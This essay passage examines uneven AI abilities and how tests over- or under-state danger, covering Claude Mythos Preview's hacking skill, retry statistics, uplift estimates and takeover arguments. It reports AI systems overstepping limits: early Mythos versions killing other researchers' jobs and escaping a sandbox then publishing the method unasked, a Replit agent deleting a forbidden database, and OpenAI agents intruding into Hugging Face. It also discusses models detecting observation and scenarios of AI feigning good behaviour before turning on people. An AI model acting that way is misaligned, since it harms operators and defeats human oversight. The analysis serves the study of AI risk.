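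Published tests often use far fewer tries than 50. Cheng and colleagues had models attack a set of smart contracts, programs that manage digital money, in simulation. They write that no model except Mythos Preview was capable of exploiting one of the contracts, based on eight tries per model. Eight failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 31%. Even a very large number of failures is evidence only about that task with those prompts and tools.

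### The best try and the worst

Kelly and colleagues studied the opposite error, in which a test makes a model look more dependable than it is. They wrote questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They then wrote close variants of each question they kept, which gave them 544 questions in groups of four.

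The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, the average for these five fell to 86%. Part of this drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time will be right four times in a row only 89% of the time if its errors are independent. When one correct answer per group was enough, all five scored 100%. The least consistent model also gave at least one correct answer in nearly every group, but was consistently right in only 19% of them.

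Because Kelly and colleagues selected questions that models had failed, these figures don't measure how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use. They do show real weaknesses, many of them in vision, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Longer reasoning helped much less with vision than with text. Counting is still a problem, as it was in the February report. In an analysis made before *HumanSightBench* added GPT-6 Astra's updated results, more than half of the counting questions got no correct answer from any of the eight models in any of the three runs.

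Assessing the risk of misuse requires knowing the best a model can do, because an attacker can discard its failures. A hospital that uses a model to check prescriptions can't discard the bad answers, so assessing reliability requires knowing the worst the model can do. A model that is right 97% of the time has only a 54% chance of getting 20 prescriptions in a row right. A score that is alarmingly high for misuse can therefore still be too low for the hospital.

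The two concerns overlap when an attacker gets only one chance. Cheng and colleagues note that real attackers value reliable attacks for this reason. In one of their tests, Mythos Preview produced an attack that worked almost every time and exploited a flaw for which the publicly known attacks were unreliable.

### What Anthropic knew about Claude Mythos, and when

Millidge had guessed, from outside Anthropic, that most of Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from training on cyberattacks. But *Claude Mythos cybersecurity capabilities* (Rathod, 2026) reports that Anthropic's security researchers wrote that they had not explicitly trained these abilities, which were "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". Anthropic is in a much better position to know. The two accounts may be closer than they look, since a model trained heavily on writing programs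 gets a lot of practice finding faults in them. Still, if Anthropic is right, asking the company what it was training the model to do would not have revealed the danger.

Anthropic did expect a strong model. Early signs during training worried it enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour review before letting staff use a new model widely. Its index of general ability later put Mythos Preview above the earlier trend, although the error bars were large because few benchmarks were hard enough to measure the model. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, thinks this should have surprised nobody, because Mythos Preview is larger than its predecessors and should benefit from its size as well as from the usual progress over time. Those are good reasons to expect a better model, but not to expect its ability to build attacks to improve so much more than its ability to find flaws.

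Opus 4.6 had given a small warning when it built working attacks on Firefox twice in several hundred attempts. If that means 400 attempts, a test with 50 attempts would have had a 78% chance of finding no working attack. The jump to Mythos Preview was very large. On ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web programs in Chrome, Mythos Preview took full control of the engine in 21 cases. No other model did so with the same software and limits.

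Anthropic detected the leap in testing, before releasing Mythos Preview to the public. Standard benchmarks were little help. The model solved every challenge on one of them in all ten tries, and Cheng and colleagues say that no public benchmark for building attacks was hard enough at the time. Anthropic learned more by asking the model to look for unknown flaws in real software. It then restricted access to partners that maintain important software.

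The first external test results for Mythos Preview were soon out of date. Anthropic reports that outside testers saw the model complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert over ten hours, but fail on a simulation of industrial equipment. Its performance was still rising when it reached the limit on how much text it could use, so the results were a lower bound. About a month after the launch, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, it became the first model to complete the second of the UK institute's two simulated networks, succeeding in three of ten tries.

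Testing was less successful at protecting Anthropic itself. An early version passed the 24-hour review and went into internal use on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the public announcement. Early versions then caused a few dozen significant incidents. One version shut down other researchers' evaluation jobs when asked to stop a single job. Another, told during a test to escape from a secure computer, did so and then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. Anthropic says it did not know how much risk these versions posed when it first gave them to staff. Its automated tests could not easily imitate long working sessions on networked computers, where the incidents occurred.

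Tests can also overstate danger. The simulated networks had no active defences and little security monitoring. Sceptics quoted by Epoch AI add that the launch of GPT-5.5, which had similar scores on cybersecurity benchmarks, caused no catastrophe. This is weak evidence against the most alarming predictions, because attackers need time to adopt new tools and safeguards may have stopped some of them.

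### The forecasting record

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task, in hours of skilled human work, a model can complete half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. The trend has been smooth enough to look like a good basis for forecasts.

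Yet most forecasters have underestimated AI progress, as Benjamin Todd found when he scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Todd himself had expected faster progress than most, but he predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September.

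As with scaling laws, results on particular tasks can be very surprising even when the overall trend is smooth. If most of the problems in a benchmark are about equally hard, a model that improves steadily will quickly go from failing nearly all of them to solving nearly all of them. The dispute over emergent abilities concerns similar jumps. A forecaster might use METR's trend to estimate when models will manage week-long tasks, but not to predict whether those tasks will include breaking into a power station's network.

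Forecasts for even a single dangerous skill, cybersecurity, have had to change quickly. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks models could do was doubling every eight months, and that by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Over a year, the earlier rate multiplies the length by 2.8 and the later one by 5.9. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend, and it was unclear whether this was a new trend or a one-time jump. AISI's measure also requires a model to succeed 80% of the time, so an attacker who can tolerate many failures could use the same model on longer tasks.

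### Estimating harm from ordinary benchmarks

The most direct way to measure a model's danger is to see how much it helps people. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define harmful uplift as the ratio

U = (performance of people with the model) / (performance of people without it),

where the people without the model can still use search engines and other ordinary tools. A ratio of 1 means the model makes no difference. Because real attacks are out of the question, participants work on safer tasks that resemble them. Trials like this can take months, and developers release new models faster than that.

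Vaccaro and colleagues therefore propose estimating uplift from benchmark scores B₁ to Bₙ, using a regression of the form

U ≈ β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ.

Researchers would fit the coefficients β to trials of older models and then use them to make an estimate for a new one. They would run more human trials as spot checks, and also whenever the estimate passed a set threshold. Each danger could have its own predictors, such as biology exams for biological weapons and attack-writing challenges for hacking.

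This would be much cheaper than repeated trials, but it assumes that the relationship between benchmarks and uplift stays the same from one model to the next. Jaggedness gives reason to doubt this. A regression that used CyberGym to predict attack-building would have had to predict a tenfold improvement from a 16-point rise. Once every new model scores 100% on a benchmark, its scores can't predict further gains. The worst case is a spike that the regression misses, because a low estimate won't trigger the human trial that would have found it. Spot checks on models with low estimates would reduce this risk, at some cost.

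There is also very little data to fit. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine published evaluations of harmful tasks, but only five report an uplift ratio, and those five give nine ratios in total, for several different tasks. Results differ even between similar trials. Anthropic's original report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave a ratio of 2.1 for planning how to acquire a biological weapon, while a later trial of the same model on that kind of task gave 1.5. The safer tasks are another source of uncertainty. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest accepting one if it explains more than 25% of the variation in performance on similar tasks, which could leave almost three quarters unexplained.

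### Adding safeguards when nobody can rule the danger out

A developer can also add safeguards without waiting for proof that a model is dangerous. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies did this in 2025, after their tests could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Anthropic likewise added filters to Mythos Preview that block dangerous requests, because it found it hard to be confident whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons.

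This approach puts the burden of uncertainty on the developer, which makes sense if missing a real danger does much more harm than a false alarm. No finite number of failed attempts can completely rule out an ability, so developers would have to choose a success rate they were willing to tolerate. They would need about 300 failures in a row to exclude a rate above 1%. As models master more of the available tests, developers will be able to clear fewer models and may end up applying the safeguards to nearly every capable one, including many that would have been harmless without them.

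Those safeguards hinder honest users, because defenders and attackers often ask for the same thing. Anthropic plans to make its generally available models block many requests to develop cyberattacks, although security professionals build such attacks to test their own systems. It has set up a process for verifying defenders so that they can keep working. Biologists who study dangerous viruses need similar exemptions, but attackers might try to exploit each exemption.

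The rule also works only for dangers that a developer has thought to list. Anthropic decided to withhold Mythos Preview from general release after seeing what the model could do to real software, although the company's safety policy did not require this.

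## Does uneven skill make advanced AI more dangerous or less?

Unevenness makes a model's abilities harder to measure and may also change how much harm the model can do. Morris and colleagues, who proposed the jaggedness index, give one argument that unevenness makes AI more dangerous and one that it makes AI less dangerous.

Morris and colleagues describe a "Golem Problem", named after the clay servant of Jewish folklore, in which a model could be superhuman at coding or science but grasp so little context that it pursues a narrow objective without anticipating the consequences. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recalls an accident of roughly this kind, in which an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database although its instructions forbade this. An employer can usually assume that an engineer skilled enough to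 manage such a database knows not to delete it, but that assumption isn't safe with a model. Morris and colleagues warn that users who see a model excel at some tasks may overestimate its ability at everything else.

Poor judgement also makes a skilled model easier to misuse. Coey (2026), in *On Jaggedness*, gives the example of a model that is good at explaining biological weapons but bad at evaluating moral intent. Coey points out that people are uneven too, but worries that models may be uneven in ways our institutions were not built to handle.

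The opposing argument is that a very jagged model is arguably less likely to escape human control than one with more even skills. A very jagged model may be a specialist that can't carry out a long plan across several fields by itself. It then depends on people to do what it can't, and those people can see what it is doing.

Both arguments can be true of the same model, because the first is about accidents and misuse, and the second is about loss of control. Morris and colleagues have no measurements for either argument and call for research on how jaggedness relates to real harm.

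### A plan with one weak step

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack on a hospital's computers takes ten steps, all of which have to work. A model succeeds at each of nine steps 99% of the time, but at the tenth only 10% of the time. A skilled criminal always succeeds at the tenth step but manages each of the others only half the time.

| Who carries out the attack | Nine steps, each | Tenth step | Whole attack |
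| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model alone | 99% | 10% | 9% |
| Criminal alone | 50% | 100% | 0.2% |
| Model, with the criminal doing the tenth step | 99% | 100% | 91% |

The weak step protects the hospital fairly well from the model acting alone, but hardly at all from the criminal who uses it. Coey writes the general case as a product. If q_AI and q_H are the model's and the person's chances at each step, and they can divide the work freely, their chance of completing the plan is

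∏ max(q_H, q_AI),

so each step goes to whoever is better at it.

Of two models that do equally well alone, the jagged one can be much more useful to a person who has the skill it lacks. A smooth model that succeeded at every step 80% of the time would complete the attack about 11% of the time, much like the jagged model. But a criminal who took over one of the smooth model's steps would raise its success rate only to 13%.

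The product formula assumes that the work divides neatly into steps. Coey notes that some jobs are too messy to divide this way, because every part mixes strong and weak skills. If the model has poor judgement about what to do next, the criminal may have to supervise the whole attack, which takes much more of their time.

The specialist argument has a similar limit, because another AI model with different strengths, or ordinary software, might do the tenth step in place of a human helper. Coey also expects people to design new sequences of tasks that use only what models are good at. An attacker could likewise look for a route into the hospital that avoids the weak step.

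A helper also has to know which step is weak. In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, stresses that AI systems work extremely well until, often unexpectedly, they don't. Mitchell describes a 2025 experiment in which Apple researchers added irrelevant details to simple arithmetic problems, such as that five of the kiwis someone had picked were rather small. All the models they tested did substantially worse. In November 2026, Kelly and colleagues tested models on elementary questions and still found that the best ones were less dependable across close variants of a question than on a single try.

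Unpredictable failures hinder attackers as well as honest users. If the criminal in the illustration took over one of the ten steps at random, the attack would succeed only about 13% of the time. But a criminal who can rehearse will find out where the model fails. A hospital can also learn where its model fails by trial and error, but the errors may injure patients.

### Watching the spikes and the floor

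Morris and colleagues propose that assessors track both a model's spikes and its general floor, the level of ability it reaches across all the skills considered. AI companies' safety policies mostly look for spikes in dangerous skills. Morris and colleagues think a rising floor gives earlier warning, because a more capable model is more likely to develop new spikes. They also argue that complex harmful plans rarely depend on a single skill. Planning a biological attack, for example, takes both reasoning and specialist knowledge, so a rising and smoother floor may mean that a model is becoming able to carry out the whole plan.

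An assessor who watched only the floor could also miss a sudden spike. Morris and colleagues give the example of an unexpected leap in the ability to find software flaws, which could endanger power grids or banks before their defences caught up.

In the ten-step illustration, improving the weak step from 10% to 50% raises the model's chance of succeeding alone from 9% to 46%, while improving the other nine from 99% to 99.9% raises it only to about 10%. The danger from a model acting alone therefore depends mostly on its weakest necessary skill, but a criminal who can already do the weak step cares mainly about the other nine. This supports tracking both the weakest skill and the stronger ones, but also suggests that a general floor is too broad a measure. A model that can't count the objects in a picture has a low floor on any list of skills that includes counting, yet it may not need to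 count to break into a hospital's network. Assessors would do better to look for the model's weakest skill among those a particular attack requires.

Coey warns that by the time a very jagged model matches people at its worst skill, it will be far beyond them at most others. Judging a model by its worst performance would therefore signal danger late, even though it sounds cautious.

### Many tries

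A model can also make up for a low success rate by trying again. If an attack has a 5% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent tries is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99%. This helps the attacker only if failed attempts use few resources and go unnoticed.

An attacker loses little from failed tries when a model is guessing at flaws in a copy of a program on the attacker's own computer, but each try in a laboratory uses up materials and weeks of work. A group that could make only ten tries would have a 40% chance of success.

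Detection makes a bigger difference. Suppose defenders notice one in ten failed tries and then shut the attacker out for good. Each try has a 5% chance of succeeding and a 9.5% chance of failing and being caught, so even with unlimited tries, the attacker's chance of succeeding before being caught is 5 / (5 + 9.5), or about 34%. If defenders notice half of the failures, that chance drops below 10%.

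The tries must also be independent. A model might average a 5% success rate because it always defeats one hospital in twenty and never defeats the rest. Retrying the same hospital would then be pointless, although an attacker who didn't care which hospital they hit could try others.

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a repository of AI models, by OpenAI's own agents shows that an AI system doesn't have to be dependable to cause a serious incident. The intrusion followed earlier probing in May, according to CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026).

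### Is unreliability a barrier to takeover?

Rabanser and colleagues provide the best evidence that models remain unreliable. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks, such as changing bookings and issuing refunds. They ran every task five times, reworded the instructions, made tools fail, and asked the models how confident they were in their work. The models' overall reliability score improved only slightly in two years, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none on the assistant tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of solving a problem and don't always choose the same one. But newer models broke the rules of the customer service tasks less often.

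In *Will AI Harm Us?*, Skorburg (2026) argues from these results that unreliability protects us, for now, against a sudden AI takeover, because every takeover scenario requires AI systems reliable enough to carry it out. In one scenario, an AI runs a criminal enterprise for months or years without getting caught. In another, it behaves well for a long time and then turns on people once robots no longer need human supply chains. Skorburg also cites a survey of companies' AI agents, which found that 68% of the agents the researchers could measure took at most ten steps before a person intervened.

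The argument is strong for plans that require a long run without mistakes. A model with a 99% chance of escaping notice on any given day would have less than a 3% chance of going unnoticed for a year. Running a hundred copies would help only if discovering one didn't lead people to look for the others.

For plans that allow retries, however, inconsistency may be no protection at all. Rabanser and colleagues measure how consistently a model succeeds or fails by running each task several times, finding the success rate p, and averaging

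(2p − 1)²

over all the tasks. The score is 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails at each task, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time at every one. Imagine a model that always solves half of its tasks and never solves the others, and a second model that solves every task half the time. Both average 50%, but the first scores 1 for consistency and the second scores 0. Given five tries at each task, the first model still solves only half of them, while the second solves about 97% at least once. An attacker who can retry would prefer the inconsistent model.

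Skorburg's example of unreliability may be of this kind. He cites a benchmark built on actual tax work, in which the best models succeeded 78% of the time on a single attempt but got five attempts in a row right only 29% of the time. If both figures describe one model, they fit a model with a 78% chance of success on each attempt at every task, since 0.78⁵ is about 0.29. Such a model would be too unreliable to file taxes unchecked, but it could probably get nearly any of these tasks right within a few tries.

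A model that retries also has to recognise its failures. Rabanser and colleagues found that, on the assistant tasks, models' confidence had become little better at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones, and some of the newest models were worse. This is a handicap in open-ended work, but it matters less in hacking, because a program that has gained access to a computer can usually confirm it.

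The experiments also provide little direct evidence about takeover. Rabanser and colleagues studied ordinary tasks with one set-up per benchmark, and did not examine deliberate attacks or whether models' goals match their users'. Skorburg still thinks unreliable AI is dangerous. He considers a recoverable catastrophe likely, perhaps from AI-assisted cyberattacks or from unreliable agents connected to weapons and infrastructure. His greatest worry is that people will rebuild their work around AI and gradually hand over control in ways that are hard to reverse.

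### The case that present weaknesses give little comfort

An OpenAI researcher takes a much darker view in *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (September 2026). Wright (2026) identifies the researcher as Daniel Selsam in *‘Runaway Industrialization’ Could Make Earth Inhospitable, OpenAI Researcher Warns*. Selsam agrees with critics that language models need far more data than people do to become competent, and that they learn only superficially once deployed. Selsam also accepts that their benchmark scores may look good partly because researchers can't simulate the novel and hostile situations of the real world. But Selsam no longer thinks these weaknesses meaningfully limit the risk from continued progress, because models' ability to steer the world can keep growing rapidly despite them.

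One reason is that models can help to improve their successors without being good at every part of research. Selsam says they have greatly sped up coding, but sees other bottlenecks, such as interpreting ambiguous experiments and deciding what to scale up. Human researchers can do those parts, just as people supply the weak steps in the ten-step attack. Morris and colleagues think a model that excelled at software engineering could speed up AI research even if its research ideas were poor. Jagged models are easier to control because they depend on people, but developers working with them may also remove the weaknesses that keep them dependent.

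Selsam's argument that AI could be catastrophic has two premises: models develop unintended goals in training and often do extreme things to achieve them, and being able to overpower humanity would give them new ways to achieve those goals. Selsam concludes that we should have no confidence in how a powerful model would behave once it realises people can no longer constrain it. We can learn little from this argument about when a model might reach that point, or whether its weaknesses would stop it first. Selsam replies that we may not learn this from tests either, because models increasingly recognise when people are watching them. This would be an especially bad form of the evaluation gap, since assessors could keep relying on a weakness after it had disappeared.

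Skorburg and Selsam could both be right about today's models. They disagree mainly about how reassuring it is to have a barrier that both expect to weaken as AI advances.

### How long does a weak spot last?

Some weak spots shrink sharply within months. Chollet (2026) introduced ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based games that come with no instructions, so players have to discover the goal by exploring. In March 2026, people could solve all the games, while the best AI systems scored below 1%. Less than six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in his review of the model.

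An assessor who in March had relied on models being unable to explore an unfamiliar system would have had to redo the assessment by September. The September score also understated what GPT-6 Astra could do with a better set-up. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) quotes ARC Prize as saying that the model reached 99% with a set-up adapted to its developer's models. The standard set-up already lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. A weakness may therefore come partly from the software around a model, which an attacker can change without training anything.

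Marcus, a longstanding critic of language models, calls the result impressive but says the key question is how robust the new ability is. He expects many problems with open-ended work in the real world. Without knowing more about how the system works, he is less confident about what new risks it may bring.

Other weaknesses have lasted much longer. Rabanser and colleagues found little improvement in consistency over two years, and the best models still struggle to count objects in pictures. Progress on ARC-AGI-3 may have been unusually fast because a game gives a clear score, which is useful in training. Philosophical Multicore argues in *Don't Treat AI's Skillset as Static* (2026) that the simplest extrapolation from recent years is that models will keep acquiring new skills as well as improving at the ones they have. That is a good reason not to treat any gap as permanent, but an assessor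 can't use it to predict which gap will close next.

Toner argued in October 2025 that the order in which AI abilities arrive matters a great deal. If AI improved evenly, people who wanted to use it for defence could wait for better models. If progress is jagged, they should push now on uses such as cyberdefence, biodefence and AI safety research, in the hope that AI becomes strong at them. For example, if models learned to break into hospital networks a year before they could reliably repair them, hospitals would be exposed for that year, even if the two skills eventually became equal.

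Toner also thinks teams of people and AI may remain important for a long time, because people can make up for the models' weak spots. She takes this as a good sign for AI control, an approach that uses other AI systems to monitor and restrict a powerful but possibly untrustworthy model. This is a more active version of the specialist argument, since it uses the period of dependence to build safeguards.

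Giving defenders a head start is harder when attackers need the same skill, because faster progress on cyberdefence may also speed up attacks. Work that only defenders need, such as writing and installing patches, avoids much of this problem. Developers have some influence over which skills come first, because they choose what to train. But if Anthropic is right that Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability was a by-product of general improvements in coding and reasoning, a company can develop a dangerous skill sooner without meaning to.
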